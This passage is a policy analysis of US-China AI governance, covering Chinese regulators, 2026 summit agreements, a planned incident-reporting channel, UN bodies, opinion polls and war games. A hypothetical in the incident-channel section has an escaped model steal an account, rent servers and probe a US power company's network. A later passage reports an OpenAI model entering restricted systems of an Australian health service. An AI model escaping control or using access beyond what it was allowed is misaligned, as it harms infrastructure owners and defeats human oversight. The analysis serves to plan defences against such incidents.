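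Chinese officials recognise extreme AI risks. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and includes a system for grading risks. But the framework is guidance for developers, and no Chinese agency has a clear mandate to test frontier models against it.

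Responsibility for AI in China is spread across many bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and infrastructure. Two security ministries deal with spying and cybercrime, while the army assesses military uses. The Asia Society thinks this is partly deliberate, because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders.

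The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, brings together much of China's technical expertise. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association does not test models itself, though several members do. The Shanghai laboratory has published a plan for managing frontier risks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but its power over training is much less clear. The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering it. US law has much the same gap.

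In practice, Chinese officials can probably go well beyond these rules. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi a few days after the company listed its shares in New York. A government that can do this to one of its best-known companies could presumably stop a training run if its leaders wanted to. But the leaders would first have to know about the danger, and the registration system does not require laboratories to report models they do not release.

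In both countries, leaders could therefore do more in an emergency than the published rules suggest, but routine oversight can be weaker than the rules make it look. China's tests are compulsory, but outsiders cannot see how often the CAC makes a developer change a model for safety reasons rather than political ones. In the United States, nobody outside the process knows what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".

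### Did China's rules slow innovation?

Sheehan argues that China introduced its rules in a way that "didn't dramatically slow down innovation", and the record broadly supports this. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so registration did not stop companies from launching products. The average lag of Chinese models behind American ones has also been fairly steady since 2023, with no sign that China fell much further behind after the rules took effect.

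The rules may still have caused modest delays. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the CAC cleared a first group of services. The lag behind American models varies so much among Chinese models that a regulatory delay of a month or two would be hard to detect, especially since chip controls and copying from American models also affected the lag.

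Sheehan's claim helps rebut the argument that any compulsory test would make a country lose the AI race, but it is less relevant to rules for extreme risks. A Chinese developer can satisfy the CAC by filtering its data and teaching a model to refuse certain questions, while it trains the next model at full speed. A test that could delay a more capable model for months would interfere with development much more directly.

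### Where the counterparts do not match

Officials from two governments can negotiate more easily if each has a counterpart with similar knowledge and powers. On AI they often do not.

| Task | United States | China | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test models** | CAISI, NSA, nuclear laboratories | Members of the AI safety association | Government agencies face a loose network |
| **Control releases** | No licensing agency, but occasional export orders | CAC | The CAC concentrates on public services and their content |
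| **Assess security threats** | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Security ministries and the army | Each side spies on the other |
| **Negotiate** | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries | Chinese negotiators cannot direct more powerful agencies |
| **Reach the leader** | Super Intelligence Force | Senior party officials | Chinese party officials rarely meet foreign negotiators |

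*Based largely on the Asia Society's account.*

The most important gap is in testing. CAISI has worked inside American companies, and the Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers have equally close access to Chinese developers. Chinese testers also seem to lack a way to test models under classified conditions, which American nuclear experts have. One likely partner, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American export blacklist. American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even when both attended the same international meetings.

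The two sides may also disagree about the purpose of testing. The US review focuses on hacking, while some Chinese researchers argue that judging a model's safety requires access to it. American officials could easily see that argument as an attempt to obtain their technology. The Asia Society suggests starting with biological and nuclear dangers, because neither government wants such weapons to spread and American officials are especially suspicious of China on cybersecurity. That seems sensible, though the discussions would have to avoid explaining how to build a weapon.

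The Asia Society may overstate the role of bureaucracy when it argues that the channel opened in Geneva in 2024 ended mainly because generalist diplomats ran it. A simpler explanation is that a new president wanted a different policy. Governments can also create institutions quickly once they agree on something. The United States set up an agency for missile inspections in January 1988, the month after it signed the INF Treaty, and its inspectors were visiting Soviet sites by July.

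That agency could recruit military officers who already knew about missiles. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, which can pay far more than a government. Either country could create an AI inspectorate within months, but it would probably take longer to staff one that did not depend on those companies for expertise.

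## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of accidents, but had not agreed on anything that would require an AI inspectorate. American officials described two further agreements from the leaders' latest meeting, but neither appears in China's account of that meeting.

The evidence for some of these commitments is stronger than for others. A text that both governments endorse is good evidence of what they agreed to, and matching statements issued separately are nearly as good. An interview in which one official describes what the other side accepted is much weaker evidence.

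### Before 2026

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It warned that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it imposed no obligations.

Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes the subject as AI "risk and safety". The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), adds global governance and economic development. Washington mainly wanted to discuss how AI could cause harm, while Beijing also wanted to discuss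 who would write the world's rules and who would have access to the technology. The delegations reflected this difference. Geopolitechs reports that technology specialists from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American side, while the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Official talks on AI then stopped for two years.

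After the US and Chinese presidents met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific statement both countries have made about AI and war. It was probably easy to agree on, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It does not rule out using AI to analyse the warning data that a leader would rely on, so a faulty system could contribute to a nuclear launch.

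### Beijing, May 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced this on 19 May without giving a date or agenda for the talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement confirmed what the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said (Malay Mail, 2026).

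The two governments described the wider relationship differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington emphasized deals afterward, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. In May the White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", while China's text from the September summit says "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese officials usually take respect to include China's claim to Taiwan. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman later called the AI dialogue "integral" to the relationship, so a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt the dialogue. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

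Opinion in China was divided. AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, and that a scholar at a leading state think tank had called for official talks to resume. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten controls anyway.

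### Washington, September 2026

Officials discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Chinese state media had also called the Geneva meeting a first, which suggests that the two governments started over rather than continuing the Geneva talks.

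Putting AI under the trade talks has the advantage that the negotiators meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so AI safety could become one more thing to trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI dialogue. It also recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts, and that they exchange methods rather than negotiate a deal.

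After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
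|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

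The two texts agree on substance, as both promise a dialogue and a channel, and neither limits what anyone may build. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text says "AI". If "SI incidents" meant only accidents with machines far beyond human ability, the channel would cover nothing that exists today. The administration probably did not mean that, since it uses the term for AI in general, but the two governments will need a common definition before they can decide what to report.

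China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will sign "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) concluded that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from growing.

### What each side wanted next

*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US Will Discuss in November's AI Dialogue"), a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says time was short in September and negotiators left the details for November. It suggests that the two sides first define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have more of a say.

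Chinese officials emphasized global rules more. In October, foreign minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). In September, a ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with dialogue with the United States alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

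Bessent's plans were more technical and involved only the United States and China. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is close to Sheehan's safety in parallel. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported in September that he also wanted a common understanding on AI agents that escape control.

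The two agendas overlap more than they did in Geneva, since both include loss of control and incident reports. They may also overlap on testing. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next"), a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests dividing the talks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. That division would help, because the two governments clearly share an interest in the first two, while "systemic risks" could include almost any economic dispute.

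### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Washington had issued new restrictions on AI chips three days earlier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the dispute over the chips.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both governments had confirmed this, it would have extended the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to any major military action.

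The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military uses of AI. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi may have accepted a more specific commitment in private that Beijing left out of its account, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into an agreement about war. The public record does not show which happened, so a planner in either military would be unwise to rely on the commitment.

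Bessent's wording also varied between humans being involved in "any military decisions" and only in "major" operations. Being involved is a weak requirement either way. An officer who approves 500 targets in a minute because a computer recommended them is involved but hardly making the decision. American policy on this may be changing too. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

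The second claim came from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", so even by his account they did not agree on a rule. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Some headlines still reported an agreement, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

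On the American side, both claims appear to rest on television interviews and not on a published text that says what each country promised.

| Commitment | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| **AI could cause catastrophic harm (2023)** | A joint declaration, with no duties |
| **Human control over nuclear use (2024)** | Matching statements from both governments |
| **AI dialogue and incident channel (2026)** | Matching statements, apart from the names |
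| **Military crisis memorandum (2026)** | A promise to sign one soon |
| **Calling the technology "super intelligence" (2026)** | American statement only, and Chinese texts still say "AI" |
| **Humans involved in major military action (2026)** | Interview with Bessent |
| **"Minimum guardrails" (2026)** | Interview with Trump |

### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no public sign that the dialogue session promised for November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it separate from the summit. A caption to Abiri's article of 24 November still said it was due that month, and China's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention a session.

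Whether the promised session took place may depend on what counts as a session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and China had already counted a discussion during trade talks as the first round. Either government could say that the leaders' conversation, or one between their officials on the same trip, kept the promise. But if officials did meet, they have published nothing about definitions, deadlines or testing, which were the reasons for meeting.

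Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they are expected to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their trade truce, which expires in January. BigGo Finance reports that they had already agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce. Neither report lists AI among the decisions expected in Miami, though the leaders could still use the meeting to set a date for the dialogue or finish the military memorandum.

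### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent says the channel will let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident with one of its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements do not explain which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side would have to do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Cold War hotline also began as little more than a communications link, but it connected leaders who would usually know what their own forces were doing. A private AI company might know about an accident many hours before its government does.

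Suppose that late on a Friday, a Chinese company loses control of an unreleased model during a test. The model uses a stolen account to rent servers in Virginia and searches for weaknesses in American networks, including a power company's. The Chinese company's engineers notice after three hours.

They first have to decide whether to tell anyone. If the threshold for an alert is physical damage, nothing reportable has happened yet, and Washington might hear nothing until the power fails. If the threshold is any loss of control, the two governments could receive so many reports of minor test failures that they would stop reading them carefully. A more workable rule might require an alert when a model is running outside its developer's control and has reached systems in the other country. The Chinese company would then have to report at once. But China's registration rules don't cover unreleased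 models, so Beijing might not know it had anything to pass on.

Six hours later, American analysts find an intruder in the power company's network and trace the tools to China. The US government has long accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure to prepare for a war, so this looks like another case. Officials begin to discuss disabling servers in China.

Bessent's Treasury Department has led the talks, but it does not defend power grids or command the military's hackers. To handle an alert from Beijing, the channel needs a duty officer around the clock, a translator, an engineer who understands the message, and a way to reach whoever is considering a response. The Asia Society found that neither government has a single body with all these abilities.

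The Americans also have to decide whether to believe the message, because an attacker could send the same one as an excuse. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that the intrusion is an accident. If they think China would report 90% of real accidents but send a false alert in only 10% of attacks, the chance of an accident after an alert rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%.

If they think China would use a false alert in 60% of attacks, it rises only to 39%. The alert would be far more convincing if Beijing also had to share evidence that outsiders could check, such as the model's activity logs and the accounts the model had stolen.

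The Americans can also learn from not receiving an alert. If they expect the channel to report 90% of real accidents, with few false alerts, silence lowers their estimate of the chance of an accident from 30% to about 5%. If they expected it to report only 30% of accidents, their estimate would fall only to 25%. So a trusted channel could make things worse when a company hides an accident from its own government, because the other side would take the silence as a sign of an attack. Each country therefore needs domestic rules for fast reporting before it can safely promise the other fast alerts.

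The United States has this problem too. Even California's law gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, the US government might hear about it from the Chinese government before the developer reports it.

Finally, the alert has to lead to action. The Americans would want to know how to recognise and stop the model, but a full answer could reveal how capable it is and which software flaws it exploits. China would want a promise that the United States would not retaliate while engineers on both sides worked on the problem, and the Americans would want a time limit on that promise. None of this requires much trust between the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. They could also rehearse an alert.

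### The United Nations

Other countries could suffer from the same accidents, and several wider bodies now deal with AI. The table compares what they can do.

| Body | Members | Powers | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts from all UN regions | Assesses evidence, makes no recommendations | First report in July 2026 |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | One session, with another in May 2027 |
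| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 signatories, none of them Western | No clear powers yet | Founding agreement |
| **Network of AI institutes** | The US and mostly its allies, without China | None over developers or members | Shared methods and joint tests |
| **Unofficial dialogues** | Researchers and former officials from both countries | None | Glossary, "red lines", research priorities |

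The United Nations is the only body here that formally brings both governments together. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has a three-year mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's first assessment found that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling them are lagging behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of danger is clear.

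The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work. That may help governments accept its findings, but it also lets them ignore the consequences. The panel covers much more than extreme risks, and the shorter papers it plans for the coming months are about the environment, child safety and how well different policies work. The United States was hostile to the panel from the start. In February 2026 it voted against approving the panel's members, while China voted in favour, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two.

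The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, had a similar imbalance. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July doubted that the United Nations would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as accidents involving open-weight models.

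### Chinese and American groupings

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing presents the organization as a way for poorer countries to build their own AI. Some experts at the Brookings meeting saw it more as a show than as a set of commitments, and noted that few African countries had signed. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

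The United States leads a separate group called Pax Silica, meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. In November the United States signed another agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by criticising "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service (2026)). China also chose to build a new body under its own leadership while calling the United Nations the main channel, though it can fairly say that its organisation is open to anyone.

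Neither group sets limits on frontier AI. Members mainly want chips, models and investment. After Washington's action against Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The experts worried that the two groups together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

The network of national AI safety institutes does more relevant work. Its members compare ways of testing models and have run joint tests, which is useful preparation for any agreement based on capability. But China is not a member, so American and Chinese testers, who would have to accept each other's results under such an agreement, have little practice working together. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The tests may not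 have changed much, but the new name fits the American government's preference for talking about standards and security.

### Scientists who kept meeting

Unofficial meetings have connected the two countries more steadily than official ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts 12 rounds of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019. The dialogue's participants have produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, last updated in January 2026. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading scientists together five times. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on five "red lines", including that AI should not copy itself without human approval or help develop weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, 88 people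 from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus on priorities for safety research.

In an unofficial dialogue in October 2025, US and Chinese economic experts also recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no country can deal with alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

Li argues that this work survived the political freeze because private foundations paid for it and researchers on both sides found it useful. Talks on climate change, by contrast, depended on support from national leaders and shrank when that support ended. The essay was too pessimistic in doubting that governments would agree on any official AI framework during Trump's presidency. But the dialogues don't seem to have had much direct influence on policy. As Li admits, American researchers who meet Chinese scientists rarely brief the people who write AI strategy in Washington, and there is no process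 for bringing the glossary into the work of the American standards agency. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Americans wonder whether they are free to disagree with it.

Li's remedies are to connect the dialogues with each country's standards bodies, hire dialogue participants into government and have them brief officials regularly. The incident channel would be a good place to start, because negotiators need shared definitions of a serious incident and loss of control, and the people who wrote the glossary have spent years on similar problems.

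So the bodies that include both the United States and China have little power, while the better-funded groupings are mostly split along US-China lines. A channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out all other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia belongs to the network of AI institutes, but neither the network nor any other body could have required OpenAI or the American government to warn Australia.

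## What surveys and crisis exercises add

A government that agreed to hold back would have to defend the agreement to its public, and in a crisis its officials might have only hours to decide whether the other side had broken it. Opinion polls give some idea of how much support restraint would have. Crisis exercises show how people with relevant experience reason when they have to choose.

### Most Americans want AI to slow down

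*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. In January, Fox News found that 59% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The other four polls were taken after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and the calls from company leaders for a slower pace.

| Poll | Sample | Choices | Result | Too fast, slow down or stop: Democrats / Republicans |
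|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September** | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up | 68% / 41% |
| **Quinnipiac, 24–27 September** | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated, keep the pace, or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% go faster | Not published |
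| **AP-NORC, 24–28 September** | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough | 76% / 54% |
| **Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October** | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly | 82% / 59% |

Support for slowing or stopping AI development was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the CBS poll a week earlier, a gap too large to be sampling error alone. Quinnipiac asked about slowing development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which gave people a reason and an end point, while CBS asked only about speed. A government might therefore win more support for a pause by explaining its purpose, although other differences between the polls could also have affected the result.

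People who want AI to slow down are not necessarily worried about extreme risks. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries might want slower progress but have no opinion on the size of training runs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans were optimistic about what AI could do for science and wanted to slow it rather than stop it.

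Polls are much less informative about treaties. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included some of the most relevant questions. It asked Americans how strongly they agreed with banning AI smarter than humans and with "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train it. But neither statement mentioned foreign inspectors or what the United States should do if China refused to join, so a person could agree with both and still oppose the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted.

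### When the question mentions China

Support for slowing down falls when people have to consider losing the lead, though several polls suggest it doesn't collapse. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down if that might mean falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

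Change Research got a more favourable answer when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April about rules rather than speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might let China take the lead. It gives no percentage, so the majority may have been narrow. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

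The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether policy should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked the same people again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for maximum speed rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Some people may have changed their answer because they recognized the purpose of the second question.

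A randomised experiment avoids that problem, because each person sees only one version. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from 2018, in which Americans read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Those who read about its dangers favoured cooperation over more military spending on AI, while the other groups supported both about equally. Many people apparently saw no conflict between the two policies until someone explained it. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and opinions about AI and China may have changed since then.

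Most questions in the newer polls are about whether the United States should hold back alone, which is the worst outcome for a country in the payoff table at the start. A treaty would restrain both countries, so someone who refuses to fall behind China might accept one, but only if they believed China would obey it. In the America's New Majority Project survey, only 4% had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

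Many Americans also wrongly believe that China leads the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. American models were several months ahead. The mistake could matter as the imagined missile gap did in the 1950s, because a president who wanted to race could appeal to many voters' existing fear of being behind. However, only 43% said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

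### Chinese opinion

The Chinese public seems to worry more about the United States than about losing control of AI. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's CISS, asked 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 to rate 17 threats to China on a five-point scale. Strategic competition with the United States came first, with about 60% rating it a high or very high threat. Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI came thirteenth, at about 30%, ahead of nuclear war.

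In the same survey, 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. A survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center also found that most Chinese people did not see the United States as a friend (OPB, 2025, *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance*). An American proposal to limit AI would meet the same suspicion. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, experts quoted by Chinese state media described both sides of the American debate as ways to hold China back (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

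Those attitudes may be easier to change than they look. CISS asked respondents to rate the United States out of 100, and gave some of them a news report about trade with the United States to read first. The average rating was 41 among people who read no report, 35 after a negative report, 48 after a positive one and 50 after a neutral one. The reports were not about AI, and the effect may not have lasted beyond the questionnaire. But the Chinese government strongly influences the news, so it could probably soften public opinion if it wanted to sign an agreement.

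The most detailed Chinese survey on restraint is older and covers only elite students. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. 35% agreed that the world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months, and 43% disagreed. American polls on similar questions, mostly taken a year earlier, had found 51% to 61% support. However, 61% of the students thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

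Chinese respondents appear to prefer rules to pauses. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) examined reactions to the open letter in academia, industry and the wider public. Its results, as cited in the student survey, show that 27% supported a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all large models. But 91% wanted compulsory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in services to society. China's government has also broadly chosen rules over pauses.

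People in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster, and having to give their WeChat IDs to get paid could have made the students cautious. One of the researchers wrote in the online discussion of the *Survey* that the students seemed amused rather than worried. Caution would matter most for questions about the government. In the student survey, 85% said the state should regulate AI, but a reader asked how many Chinese respondents would say the same about anything else, and the researchers had found no survey data on this.

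### What researchers in the two countries think

Nobody appears to have asked a representative group of AI researchers in both countries the same questions about a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) was still proposing in July to survey American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and which methods could address them. It predicted many contradictory answers, with perhaps some surprising agreement between the two countries. The survey of AI researchers cited in the introduction shows that many take extreme risks seriously, but not which agreements they would accept.

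The evidence on Chinese scientists' views consists mostly of statements by prominent people. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI wants a halt and looked for encouraging statements, so the collection cannot show how common such views are. Xiao and colleagues report that many experts in the unofficial dialogues have similar concerns regardless of politics, but people who think talking to the other side is pointless are unlikely to attend.

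### Intelligence Rising

Players in crisis exercises have to deal with the consequences of their choices during the game. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known game about an AI race, typically four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. A moderator decides how the rest of the world responds to their moves.

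The game's three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually ended up racing each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often made it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last.

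TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a crisis game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

The announcement reflected the moderator's judgement, not a decision by China, and a different moderator might have had Beijing restrict rare earths instead, as it did in 2025. The lessons from the 43 games come from structured interviews with the facilitators, not from a count of moves. They show that races and broken agreements are easy to produce with intelligent players, but they do not provide a cooperation rate to compare with Gan's results.

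### RAND's crises

In RAND's shorter "Day After" exercises, players advise the American president. Girven reports that by October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each session lasts two hours, so the total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per session. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

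In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to the US-China race, six times. Players first learned from American intelligence that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the formal models, the choice between restraint and racing depends on the same two factors, the danger of a race and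 the reward for winning it alone.

The players also had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. RAND's other exercises produced similar requests. In an exercise about an attack by AI agents, players asked for rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written in advance (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). For a biological crisis, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, in *Infinite Potential*) list better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need much of this before it could work. Still, RAND designed the exercises to find out how the government should prepare, so the players' requests for more preparation are not surprising.

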